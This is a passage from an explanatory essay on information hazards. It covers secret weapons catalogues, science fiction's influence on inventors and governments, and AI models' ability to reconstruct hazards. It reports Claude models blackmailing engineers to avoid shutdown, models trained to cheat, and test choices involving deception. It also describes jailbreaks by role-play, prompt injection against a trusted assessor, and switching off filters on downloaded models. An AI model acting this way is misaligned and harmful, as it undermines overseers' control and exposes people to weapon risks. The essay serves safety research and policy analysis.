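Some researchers have proposed using an AI system as a reader whose memory can be erased. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), by Matthew Stephenson, Andrew Miller and colleagues, addresses an old problem in economics. A buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, but after seeing it has no need to pay. Under the proposal, the inventor and the buyer would send AI agents into a sealed computer to inspect the idea and bargain over it. If the agents didn't reach a deal, the computer would delete everything.

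Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, make a more general proposal in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025). Several parties would give their secrets to a capable model that keeps no memory between tasks and can output only what they agreed on beforehand.

A biologist frightened by an idea could use such a system to check it against a secret catalogue. The model would return one of three answers: the danger is already listed, it is new and serious, or the idea probably wouldn't work. The biologist would learn nothing else about the catalogue, and its keeper would learn about the idea only if it was serious. This might have helped Bostrom's imaginary Szilard, who could persuade his colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why. The system could also handle questions such as whether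 a weapon is plausible, which a zero-knowledge proof can't handle because nobody can state them precisely in mathematics.

But readers can't check a model's verdict for themselves as they could a proof, so they have to trust the model's judgement. Testing the model on known cases would help, although it may do well on those and still misjudge an idea unlike anything before it. If three models each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a danger, all three would do so in only 1 in 1,000 cases, but models that learned from much the same text are likely to share mistakes, so the real rate would probably be higher. An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in a submission to make it reveal entries, and a careless colleague could do the same to get something dangerous approved.

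Users would also have to trust the computer and its operator. Someone has to show that the computer runs the program everybody agreed to, that it deletes its inputs, and that nobody can read its memory while it works. Chip makers sell processors designed for this, but security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from them. The remaining risk may be acceptable for a company's trade secrets, but a government might reasonably refuse to put its whole list of feared weapons into one such machine.

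Even a perfect assessor reveals some information with each answer. A single yes or no reveals very little, but if a user may ask about groups of options, eight such answers are enough to identify one option among 200. The operator would therefore have to limit how many questions each person asks, as SecureDNA does, and check that one person isn't using several names. A long written explanation would help an honest biologist more than a yes or no, but it could reveal the secret in a single reply.

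## Do science fiction and futurism already serve as catalogues?

Novelists and futurists have been publishing dangerous ideas for more than a century. Few of their works are lists, and hardly any rank the dangers. But their speculation has inspired inventors, alarmed the authorities and persuaded governments to prepare, and official catalogues might do the same.

### What Szilard took from H. G. Wells

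In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described a world war in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities. According to the novel's page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Wells got his physics from books by three scientists, including Ernest Rutherford.

Leo Szilard's own account, given decades later, suggests that an expert's denial prompted his idea of the nuclear chain reaction more directly than H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which often gets the credit. He read the novel in Berlin in 1932 and it made a great impression on him, but he took it as fiction and did not ask whether such things could happen. In September 1933, in London, he read in a newspaper that Rutherford had dismissed large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". That set him thinking, and the chain reaction occurred to him as he crossed a street.

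Wells mattered more the following year, when Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction. Szilard wanted to keep the patent secret because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean. His colleagues could have read the same novel, but they weren't interested in his idea. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England.

John Brunner's influence on computing is easier to trace. His novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) features a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through a computer network and that nobody can remove. A few years later John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox in California, wrote programs that copied themselves onto idle computers to do useful work. They called these programs worms and credited Brunner. One worm malfunctioned and crashed dozens of computers overnight, but the researchers had prepared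 a signal that told every copy to stop.

Brunner supplied an idea but no code. Programmers might well have developed it without him, since a program had already moved itself between computers in 1971.

### The investigation of "Deadline"

In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Deadline", Cleve Cartmill's story about a uranium bomb. The story was accurate enough that military intelligence suspected a leak from the Manhattan Project. The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, gave an investigator Cartmill's address in Manhattan Beach, California. Boing Boing's *Science fiction writers implicated in vast A-bomb conspiracy, 1944* (2008), which summarises a column by the novelist Robert Silverberg, says the shared name seemed too obvious a coincidence to ignore.

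The technical material had an innocent explanation. Cartmill told investigators that most of it came from Campbell's letters and the rest from his own general knowledge, according to a history quoted by the Lyncean Group, a science discussion club. Atomic weapons were also familiar in fiction. Flying Cars and Food Pills, a website on old visions of the future, mentions a 1940 magazine serial about an atomic-powered Nazi takeover of America, and Robert Heinlein had written atomic stories for Campbell's own magazine.

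Scientifictionist (1946), an amateur magazine, reported that Campbell persuaded the army not to suppress such stories, because their disappearance would be "a deadly tip-off to the enemy". The report may well rest on Campbell's word, but the argument was sound. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov had inferred that America had a bomb project from physicists' sudden silence.

Campbell's argument is weaker if the silence is gradual or short. If a monthly magazine printed an atomic story in one issue out of four, at random, three months without one would happen by chance 42% of the time, and a foreign reader could infer nothing from the gap. A year without one would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

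### The president's thriller

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Crowley recounts in *Germs* that a molecular biologist urged President Clinton to read it. Clinton then asked friends, cabinet members and even the Republican Speaker of the House what they thought of it. According to an account quoted in Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse*, Clinton took the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, aside to ask whether the plot was plausible. Preston's acknowledgements listed more than 100 experts, some of them officials in Clinton's administration.

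On 10 April 1998 Clinton met scientists and cabinet members to discuss biological attacks. *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (National Library of Medicine, 1998) shows the biologists Joshua Lederberg and Craig Venter among them. *Time* quotes the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw as saying the meeting resulted from Clinton's reading the novel. By early 1999 the government was stockpiling vaccines and had set aside several hundred million dollars for research.

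Clinton gave the novel a smaller role. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), published in Public Papers of the Presidents, he said he found Preston's sources "fairly credible", but he pointed to the Tokyo subway attack, other terrorist attacks and the remains of the Soviet weapons programmes as well. The novel probably affected when he acted more than whether he was worried. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the new spending an exaggerated response to science fiction.

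Critics soon showed that Preston's virus was implausible. Lederberg had reportedly advised him to use it instead of anthrax, the weapon in his original plot. If so, Preston alarmed defenders without directing attackers to the weapon that experts took more seriously. The mistake did little harm to the defence, because better disease detection and faster vaccine development would help against many pathogens, but an attacker who copied the plot would have needed the virus to work.

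Official reactions to the novel may have been riskier than the novel itself. In the January 1999 interview, Clinton said that a very small laboratory with the right materials could produce enough of a biological weapon to kill a large number of people. Twelve weeks later came Ayman al-Zawahiri's message about his enemies' warnings. There is no evidence that al-Zawahiri had read the interview, but Clinton's remark is a good example of the warnings his message described.

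### France hires the novelists

In 2019 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces launched Red Team Défense, a group of science-fiction writers, scriptwriters and illustrators who imagined future threats to France. They had no military experience and were given creative freedom, though the ministry's *Menaces du futur* (2023) says they worked closely with scientists and soldiers. The ministry published some of their scenarios and classified others.

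The published scenarios include pirates and a conflict in space. Université PSL, which ran the project, says they also include landscapes that genetic engineering has turned into deadly "green zones". In June 2023 the university presented the last two scenarios, one of which features an army whose soldiers instantly receive new skills through brain implants. These stories describe consequences vividly but give little detail about methods, so they would hardly shorten an attacker's search.

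It is hard to tell what the secret scenarios achieved. According to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, a speaker from the defence innovation agency said that COVID-19 had resembled one of the team's scenarios. That is weak evidence of foresight, since most governments already listed pandemics as a risk. A researcher writing for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was concerned about the project's effect on democracy and found no critical debate about it in France or abroad.

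### Fourteen years of mirror cells

Mirror life also appeared in fiction long before the scientists' 2024 warning. Asimov Press traces it to a 1950 story by Arthur C. Clarke, in which an accident turns a power-plant worker into his own mirror image. In 2010 Robin Hanson discussed the danger of mirror cells on his blog. Harvard Origins of Life Initiative's *Building a parallel universe* (2010), a magazine article about scientists who wanted to make such cells, described the best case as a new branch of biology and the worst case as a new ice age.

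For the next 14 years, as far as anyone knows, nobody prepared a defence or tried to misuse the idea. The simplest explanation, that mirror cells were too far off to interest either side, can't be complete, because they were still far off in 2024, when scientists and governments responded.

The 2010 article vividly described an ice age, which sounds like the plot of a film and gives a reader little reason to ask an immunologist about infections. Biologists could also read the article as a description of an exciting project, and in 2019 some proposed carrying it out.

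The 2024 warning had much more credible authors, including two Nobel laureates, 16 members of national academies and several people who had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. One was Venter, whose lecture had given the project's leader, Dimitar Sasselov, the idea.

A simple calculation shows why it mattered so much who gave the warning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that mirror bacteria are a serious danger. If a blogger who enjoys strange ideas is twice as likely to write about the danger when it is real as when it is not, a blog post raises the official's estimate to about 2%. If scientists are 50 times as likely to renounce their own project when the danger is real, their statement raises the estimate from 1% to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but an attacker could reason the same way.

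An official catalogue can create an attention hazard even if novelists have already described every entry, because readers have more reason to trust a selection with experts' names on it.

### What futurists leave out

Futurists' lists of existential risks come closer to an official catalogue. Bostrom's list in *Existential Risks* (2002) includes engineered pathogens, badly programmed superintelligence, the misuse of nanotechnology and "something unforeseen". He added the last because it would be foolish to assume that anyone had thought of everything. He also named the dangers he had left out as too unlikely, such as supervolcanoes, so readers could disagree with him.

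Readers can't judge a danger that an author leaves out because it is too dangerous to mention. The novelist Tom Clancy kept the idea of a terrorist nuclear bomb in *The Sum of All Fears* (1991) but altered some technical details. He wrote in an afterword that he did this to salve his conscience, although he didn't expect it to make any difference. Some biosecurity specialists go further and keep whole ideas to themselves. When the mirror-bacteria warning appeared, one reader was relieved that the field finally had a worst case people could discuss, because outsiders had found it hard to judge how serious its hidden worries were.

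A published list can also draw attention to the wrong entry. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, and called the result "gray goo". By 2004 he said he wished he had never used the term. It had come to dominate public discussion of nanotechnology, drawing attention away from dangers he considered more pressing.

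### When AI models learn from the warnings

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of public text, including stories about murderous robots and researchers' accounts of how AI could go wrong. If models learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, the stories and warnings could help cause the behaviour they describe, even if no attacker uses them.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model then chose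 between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios, involving behaviour such as deception or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

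The model with the extra bad examples did no worse than chance, which would give 50%. Those examples raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 percentage points on familiar scenarios and not at all on the others. The good examples had a much larger and lasting effect. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Oddly, the model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Tice and colleagues could afford to train each version only once, and a multiple-choice answer is a poor guide to what a model would do with real tools.

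A post about the same research, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, gives a reason not to rely on later training alone. When developers fine-tuned the finished models on harmless material, the models drifted back towards the tendencies they had learned earlier.

OpenAI then tried the same documents on a stronger model, similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents shifted the multiple-choice answers in the expected direction, but by less than in the weaker model. After training in reasoning, the model behaved about equally well in realistic tasks whether it had read about good AIs, bad AIs or neither. In conversation, it behaved at least as well after reading either kind of document as it did without them. Perhaps reading about misbehaviour makes a model more alert to it. OpenAI added the documents only late in training, and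 cautions that other texts or an earlier start might have had more effect.

Anthropic's researchers are more inclined to blame fiction. In invented scenarios, some Claude models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the models "most likely" learned such expectations from science fiction. Their evidence is indirect. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, as if it were playing a stock character. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. This shows that good stories can help, but it doesn't show that science fiction caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues put much of the blame on gaps in safety training. Training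 on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas brought misbehaviour on similar tests close to zero.

Writers who warn about AI have an interest in the answer. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems deceive their makers, and Tice and colleagues based some of their test questions on it. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". It also cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which fake documents saying that Claude often cheated made Claude cheat more, but later training removed most of the effect.

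The size of Tice and colleagues' experiment supports the group's point about single stories. They added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of bad examples during the main phase of training, as much text as roughly 375,000 stories of 10,000 words each. Adding a tenth of that amount near the end had a larger effect, but that would still be tens of thousands of stories.

If the effect turns out to matter, AI companies can deal with it by choosing what their models learn from, without asking anyone to stop writing. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged about 9% of the main training text, and adding good examples worked better than filtering. The compilers of a weapons catalogue have no such control over what people read.

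## What changes when AI models can reconstruct a hazard from public fragments?

AI companies can choose what their models are trained on, but a model can also infer things that its training data doesn't state. Much dangerous knowledge has been public in pieces without doing harm, because combining the pieces took too much work. The theorem that two researchers used to break SIKE had been in print for 25 years. When biologists proposed making mirror bacteria in 2019, any university library had books on immunology, but no immunologist took part in the discussion.

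A person who wanted to assemble a hazard from public sources had to:

1. find the relevant papers among millions of others;
2. translate them from foreign languages and from the jargon of other fields;
3. connect facts that no single author had put together;
4. rank the resulting ideas by how well they would probably work;
5. troubleshoot whatever went wrong in practice.

AI models have largely taken over the first two steps. They can explain a Japanese chemistry paper to someone who knows neither Japanese nor chemistry. The evidence on the other three steps is mixed. In the earlier mathematical model, the first four steps mostly determine the rediscovery rate λ, and the fifth determines much of the build time b, so AI could change one without changing the other.

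### Inferring what nobody wrote down

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on thousands of statements giving the distance from known cities to a place called "City 50337". No statement named the place or mentioned a city within 2,000 kilometres of it. Afterwards, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and say what people eat there. In other tests, models trained on only individual coin tosses could say the coin was biased, and models trained on only pairs of numbers could state the rule connecting them. The researchers did not let the models reason in writing, so the models had probably made these inferences during training.

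The experiment addressed a weakness in censoring training data. A developer might delete every mention of a dangerous fact and still leave enough hints for a model to recover it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 wherever the researchers compared the two, which suggests that the problem will grow as models improve. But the models were unreliable and never learned some of the rules. The clues were also much better organised than those to a real hazard would be. The researchers supplied about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, all with the same label, whereas the clues to an unrecognised weapon have no common label and some of them are wrong.

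Later experiments found the same ability in other forms. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several of them. Models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure without being told, and a model trained to answer with nineteenth-century bird names began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret later data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that models can describe their own trained habits only in some circumstances. None of these models discovered anything about the world that people didn't already know.

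A current model can search for documents, read them and reason about them step by step, so it doesn't need to have absorbed the clues to a hazard beforehand. Inference during training is therefore probably no longer the main way a model would assemble one. A company can at least watch for this searching and reasoning when the model runs on the company's computers.

### A contest with AI agents

The best public record of AI agents working on a sensitive problem comes from a contest that followed Google's announcement about elliptic-curve cryptography, in which Google withheld its circuits. In late May 2026 Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, opened ecdsa.fail, where anyone could submit a circuit for the same step of the attack. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, with lower scores being better. A program checked each entry, and successful ones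 became public so others could build on them.

More than a hundred people took part, many working with AI agents. By 26 July they had cut the score by 86.1% (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026, *ECDSA.Fail*). The best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, compared with 2,715 qubits and almost 4 million gates at the start. The percentage makes the result look better than it was, because the starting circuit was poor and a 72% cut would only have matched Google's score. The contest circuit also performed a slightly easier task than Google's. But a version adapted to perform the same task still scored about a third lower than Google's, although the counting rules differ somewhat.

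The agents were much better at refining ideas than at connecting them. Long and colleagues classified 400 of the accepted changes and found that 244 mainly removed or narrowed unnecessary operations in the circuit, while only two mainly replaced one algorithm with another. An important early improvement came from a design that André Schrottenloher published in early June, adapting a technique from a paper by Tanuj Khattar of Google and colleagues. This was apparently the same paper in which Google's team had left its main clue. The technique was public, but no agent in the contest's records applied it to this problem before Schrottenloher did. Agents then quickly implemented and improved it.

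This is only weak evidence that agents couldn't have made the connection, because the contest was a few days old and few people had joined. After the July cutoff, a participant working with agents combined two older ideas into a new kind of circuit, which lowered the score by another 16%. We also can't tell how far the same people would have got without AI, because they chose their own tools and nobody recorded all the failed attempts.

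The contest had two advantages that an attacker might lack. Participants learned from each other's successes and published failures, whereas an attacker working in secret would have to repeat many of those failures. Agents could also easily use a program to check whether each change had helped. Attackers in computer security can often do something similar by testing whether their code breaks into a test machine, but nobody can score an idea for a new pathogen that way. AI search should therefore raise the rediscovery rate sooner for software flaws and codebreaking than for most biological weapons.

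### What beginners gained in the laboratory

Biology also requires someone to do the work by hand. AI models had already beaten expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether such models could help beginners in a real laboratory (METR, 2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

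The AI group did get further before failing, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

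*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) draws on the participants' notebooks and conversations to trace the result partly to the models' frequent bad advice. Many readers had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach, but one task began with a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. However, many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among those with a real chance may have been as high as 41%. The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

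A new trial with current models might therefore find a larger benefit, but the newer evidence comes from work on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised beginners' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a virology test with long answers, where people without AI did about as well. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), beginners had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from either the company's Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help. The trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also reveals little about how much either adds to an ordinary web search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

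The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI models than beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Beginners may therefore be the wrong people to study, but there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists.

Biosecurity researchers also disagree about how much inexperience would hold an attacker back. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, separate skills that people pick up quickly from judgement that takes years. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to work out why an unfamiliar experiment failed takes years, but an attacker repeating a well-documented procedure may not need that ability. The distinction is useful, but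 the Active Site trial gives reason for caution about the timetable, because eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory were not enough for more than 90% of the volunteers. Machines may eventually do some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a model that wrote a working procedure for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA.

Even a large gain in laboratory skill might not raise the danger proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Most people who acquire the skill don't want to hurt anyone, and those who do would still have to choose a weapon, obtain materials and avoid arrest.

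AI companies' own assessments separate known weapons from new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. But it thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. A catalogue of unbuilt technologies consists of novel weapons, so on this evidence models do not yet make it redundant.

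### The model with faster attackers

Suppose that AI does eventually help with all five steps. In the earlier example, the higher rediscovery rate was 5% a year and attackers needed 5 years to build the weapon. Now let λ be 0.3, so that an unpublished idea waits a little over three years on average before attackers find it, and let the build time b be 2 years. The horizon is still 20 years, and publication still has a 30% chance of alerting attackers at once. The same formulas then give:

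| Choice | Chance of an undefended attack |
|---|---|
| Stay silent | Over 99% |
| Publish, with a defence that takes 10 years | 94% |
| Publish, with a defence that takes 4 years | 62% |
| Publish, with a defence that takes 2 years | 0% |

Staying silent about a hazard now offers almost no protection. If a defence takes ten years to develop, publishing would be the better choice unless it had more than a 95% chance of alerting attackers, but it lowers the danger by only about 6 percentage points. Cutting the development time to four years lowers it by another 32 points.

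Publishing more carefully achieves much less. If the analyst could warn defenders without any chance of alerting attackers, the danger would fall only from 94% to 91%, because attackers would probably find the idea on their own well before the ten years ended. Reducing the danger to 62% through secrecy alone would require cutting the rediscovery rate from 30% a year to about 5%. Fast defence therefore matters more than secrecy once attackers can find ideas this easily. The defences worth funding in advance are those that don't depend on knowing the weapon, such as faster vaccine development and better detection of unfamiliar diseases.

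Slowing attackers still helps, especially at the building stage. If controls on materials lengthened the build time from 2 years to 4, a defence that takes 4 years would be ready in time and the 62% would fall to zero. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* mentions one such control, compulsory screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others asked US lawmakers for it in an open letter, warning that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. If it does, preventing attacks will depend more on controlling materials.

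The new numbers are also invented, and AI may not change λ and b together. The contest suggests that a λ of 0.3 could already be realistic for some problems in cryptography, but the laboratory trials give little reason to think that b has fallen to 2 years in biology. If attackers found ideas just as fast but still needed 5 years to build the weapon, publishing would leave an 84% chance of an undefended attack if the defence took ten years to develop, and no chance if it took five. If no defence is possible, the chance at these speeds is over 99% with or without publication, so the decision to publish hardly matters unless it leads to prevention or control.

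### Do warnings become more dangerous or less?

AI might also change how much a warning helps attackers, and there are good arguments in both directions.

On one view, attention hazards shrink, because a published list saves an attacker less time when searching is faster. The hypothetical attacker with 200 options, who needed three months to check each one, would take about 25 years on average to find the one that worked. Suppose a model can assess all 200 in a day, and it correctly flags the workable option but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The attacker then has about 11 candidates to test, and finding the right one takes 18 months on average. A published list that put the right option first would still save 15 of those months, compared with more than 24 years without the model.

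On the other view, attention hazards grow, because attackers get from a model only what they think to ask for. Ayman al-Zawahiri could have read about germ weapons long before his enemies' warnings made him interested in them. If models can do everything else, the only obstacle left for an attacker is choosing what to ask about, and a warning removes it. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of settling on a particular weapon and, if they do, a 1% chance of succeeding with it. A warning that raises the 5% to 50% adds 0.45 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack. If AI has raised the chance of success from 1% to 20%, the same warning adds 9 percentage points, 20 times as much.

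The closest thing to a direct test is Esvelt (2025), *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who first took the mirror-bacteria problem to David Relman, ran the test before the 2024 technical report appeared, so no model could have been trained on its findings. He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the danger, an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror-image bacterium. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 as well as the web, and two had only the web. He scored the answers out of 100 by how well they matched the report.

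| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Sonnet 3.5 | 28.5 |
| Biologists with the web only | 43.5 |
| A 2010 magazine article, for comparison | 36 |
| Sonnet 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Most of the biologists accepted a mistake that the model stated confidently. Esvelt tried not to give anything away, but he kept asking for examples and telling the model to think again, whether or not it was right. He also knew there was something to find.

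The study was tiny, a model did the grading, and Esvelt could not rule out having dropped hints. But it suggests that attention hazards may grow before they shrink. Esvelt distinguishes four stages. At the first, a model can't explain a new threat even to someone who already knows about it, as with Haiku. At the second, it can explain the threat only to someone who already knows about it, as Sonnet did. At the third, it would reveal the threat to an expert who didn't know about it, and at the fourth, to anybody. A public warning helps an attacker most at the second stage, because it tells everyone that there is something to find, and it adds little by the fourth.

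It isn't clear which stage the models of late 2026 have reached. Esvelt has also shown that chatbots will rank dangers. In a conversation described in Dance's New York Times article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Google's Gemini ranked animal diseases by how much they could damage the meat industry, but Esvelt is an expert and had chosen the category. OpenAI has started to measure the more worrying ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two new tests. In one, a model predicts whether unpublished biology experiments will support particular hypotheses, which is a form of ranking. In the other, it has to invent new computational methods, because OpenAI thinks open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous research nobody has anticipated. The first test uses only 21 results from seven academics, so it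 is too small to show much yet.

Nobody can repeat Esvelt's test with mirror bacteria, because the report is probably in newer models' training data. A repeat would need another danger that is still secret, and testers would have to reveal it to whoever ran the model. Esvelt suggests inviting biologists with undisclosed concerns to question new models in a secure setting. Alternatively, a biologist could train a model to recognise a particular secret threat and use it to scan conversations between other models for that threat. The monitoring model would contain the secret, so somebody would have to guard it as carefully as a classified catalogue.

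### Taking facts out of the training text

If a model could reveal a hazard, its developer can try to keep the relevant knowledge out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on text from which researchers had filtered dangerous biology. Filtering appeals especially to companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then retrain the model. Users can often retrain a model to stop refusing requests, but it is harder to restore knowledge the model never had. The most resistant version combined filtering with safeguards added after training. The choice of filter also mattered, since one with several stages did less damage to the models' general knowledge but was slightly worse at removing dangerous knowledge.

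Leaving hazardous compounds out of a dataset doesn't guarantee that a model trained on it can't predict their properties. *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) describes a drug-discovery model that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours when its developers tested how it could be misused. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new. Nobody made the new ones, so their toxicity is only a prediction. Campbell and colleagues point out that developers who omit hazardous compounds can't control what a model extrapolates, although in their own experiments omission often made the predictions unreliable. They propose adding random errors to the sensitive part of a dataset instead, so that researchers can share the rest. But they accept that accurate toxicity predictions also prevent accidents, and the added errors could mislead people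 responsible for safety.

Filtering training data has two limits that better filters can't remove. A model that never learned a fact can still read it in a document that a user supplies or that it finds on the web. Developers can also filter only what they recognise as dangerous. In 2019 no filter would have flagged mirror bacteria, because experts thought they were an exciting project. Filtering out information about future weapons requires a list of them, so AI gives governments and companies a new reason to keep a private catalogue. The engineers who build the filters would also need to see it, which adds a new group to those with access.

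### Refusals and downloadable models

Most companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters to block them. These safeguards help only when the filter detects the danger and the company controls the model.

Dangerous biology is hard to recognise because it looks much like ordinary biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they had stopped too many harmless requests, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company now offers the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has the stronger safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos. Managed access to a model depends as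 much on judging applicants correctly as managed access to a dataset does.

Esvelt wants companies to restrict much more biological information to approved users. He has got dangerous answers from chatbots by posing as a crime writer or an ethicist. He told Dance, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." If he is right, chatbots' refusals work worst for dangers that nobody has catalogued yet.

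A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose the attacker with 200 options asks a model about each one, and it refuses to discuss 20, including the one that works. Trying only those 20 cuts the average search from about 100 attempts to about 10. If the model refused to discuss 150, the attacker would learn much less, but thousands of honest biologists would also get less help from it. Narrow blocks are more convenient for biologists but reveal more, as the December list of encryption algorithms did when readers searched it for clues.

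None of this restrains people who run a model on their own computers, because, as Campbell and colleagues point out, they can switch off any filter on its answers. Refusals by the leading companies therefore keep a hazard hidden only until downloadable models are good enough to explain it. If that takes a year, defenders gain a year, which is worth having if a defence takes four years to develop but hardly matters if it takes twenty.

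Companies that release a new model often argue that it adds little to what people can already get. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 partly for this reason. The argument is reasonable for any single release, but if every company measures its model against the last one released, the danger can grow a little each time without anyone being responsible for the total. Shevlane and Dafoe saw the same weakness in scientists' excuses for publishing.

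### Can an AI's answer be Restricted Data?

The legal definition of Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapon design, includes no requirement about who or what produces the data. A correct weapon design from an AI model could therefore be legally secret as soon as the model produces it. But the courts have left open whether this automatic secrecy binds private citizens, and there appears to be no ruling on AI models.

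Disclosing a restricted design is a crime only if the person intends, or has reason to expect, that it will harm the United States or help another country. Someone who posts a design generated by an AI model online could meet that test. It is much less clear whether a company discloses anything when its model answers a customer, or what reason the company had to believe that the answer was right. Users who keep the design to themselves may be acting legally, since officials have said that the law doesn't forbid possession.

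AI models also make relevant again the government's 1979 argument that harmless public facts can become secret when someone combines them. A model combines public facts in nearly every answer, so this theory could cover much of what models write about nuclear weapons, including answers to students. The company that makes a model couldn't check which answers are covered, because its engineers don't know what is secret. The list of warning signs that the government gave Anthropic in 2025 is more practical, since it lets the company block suspicious conversations without anyone deciding whether a particular answer is secret.

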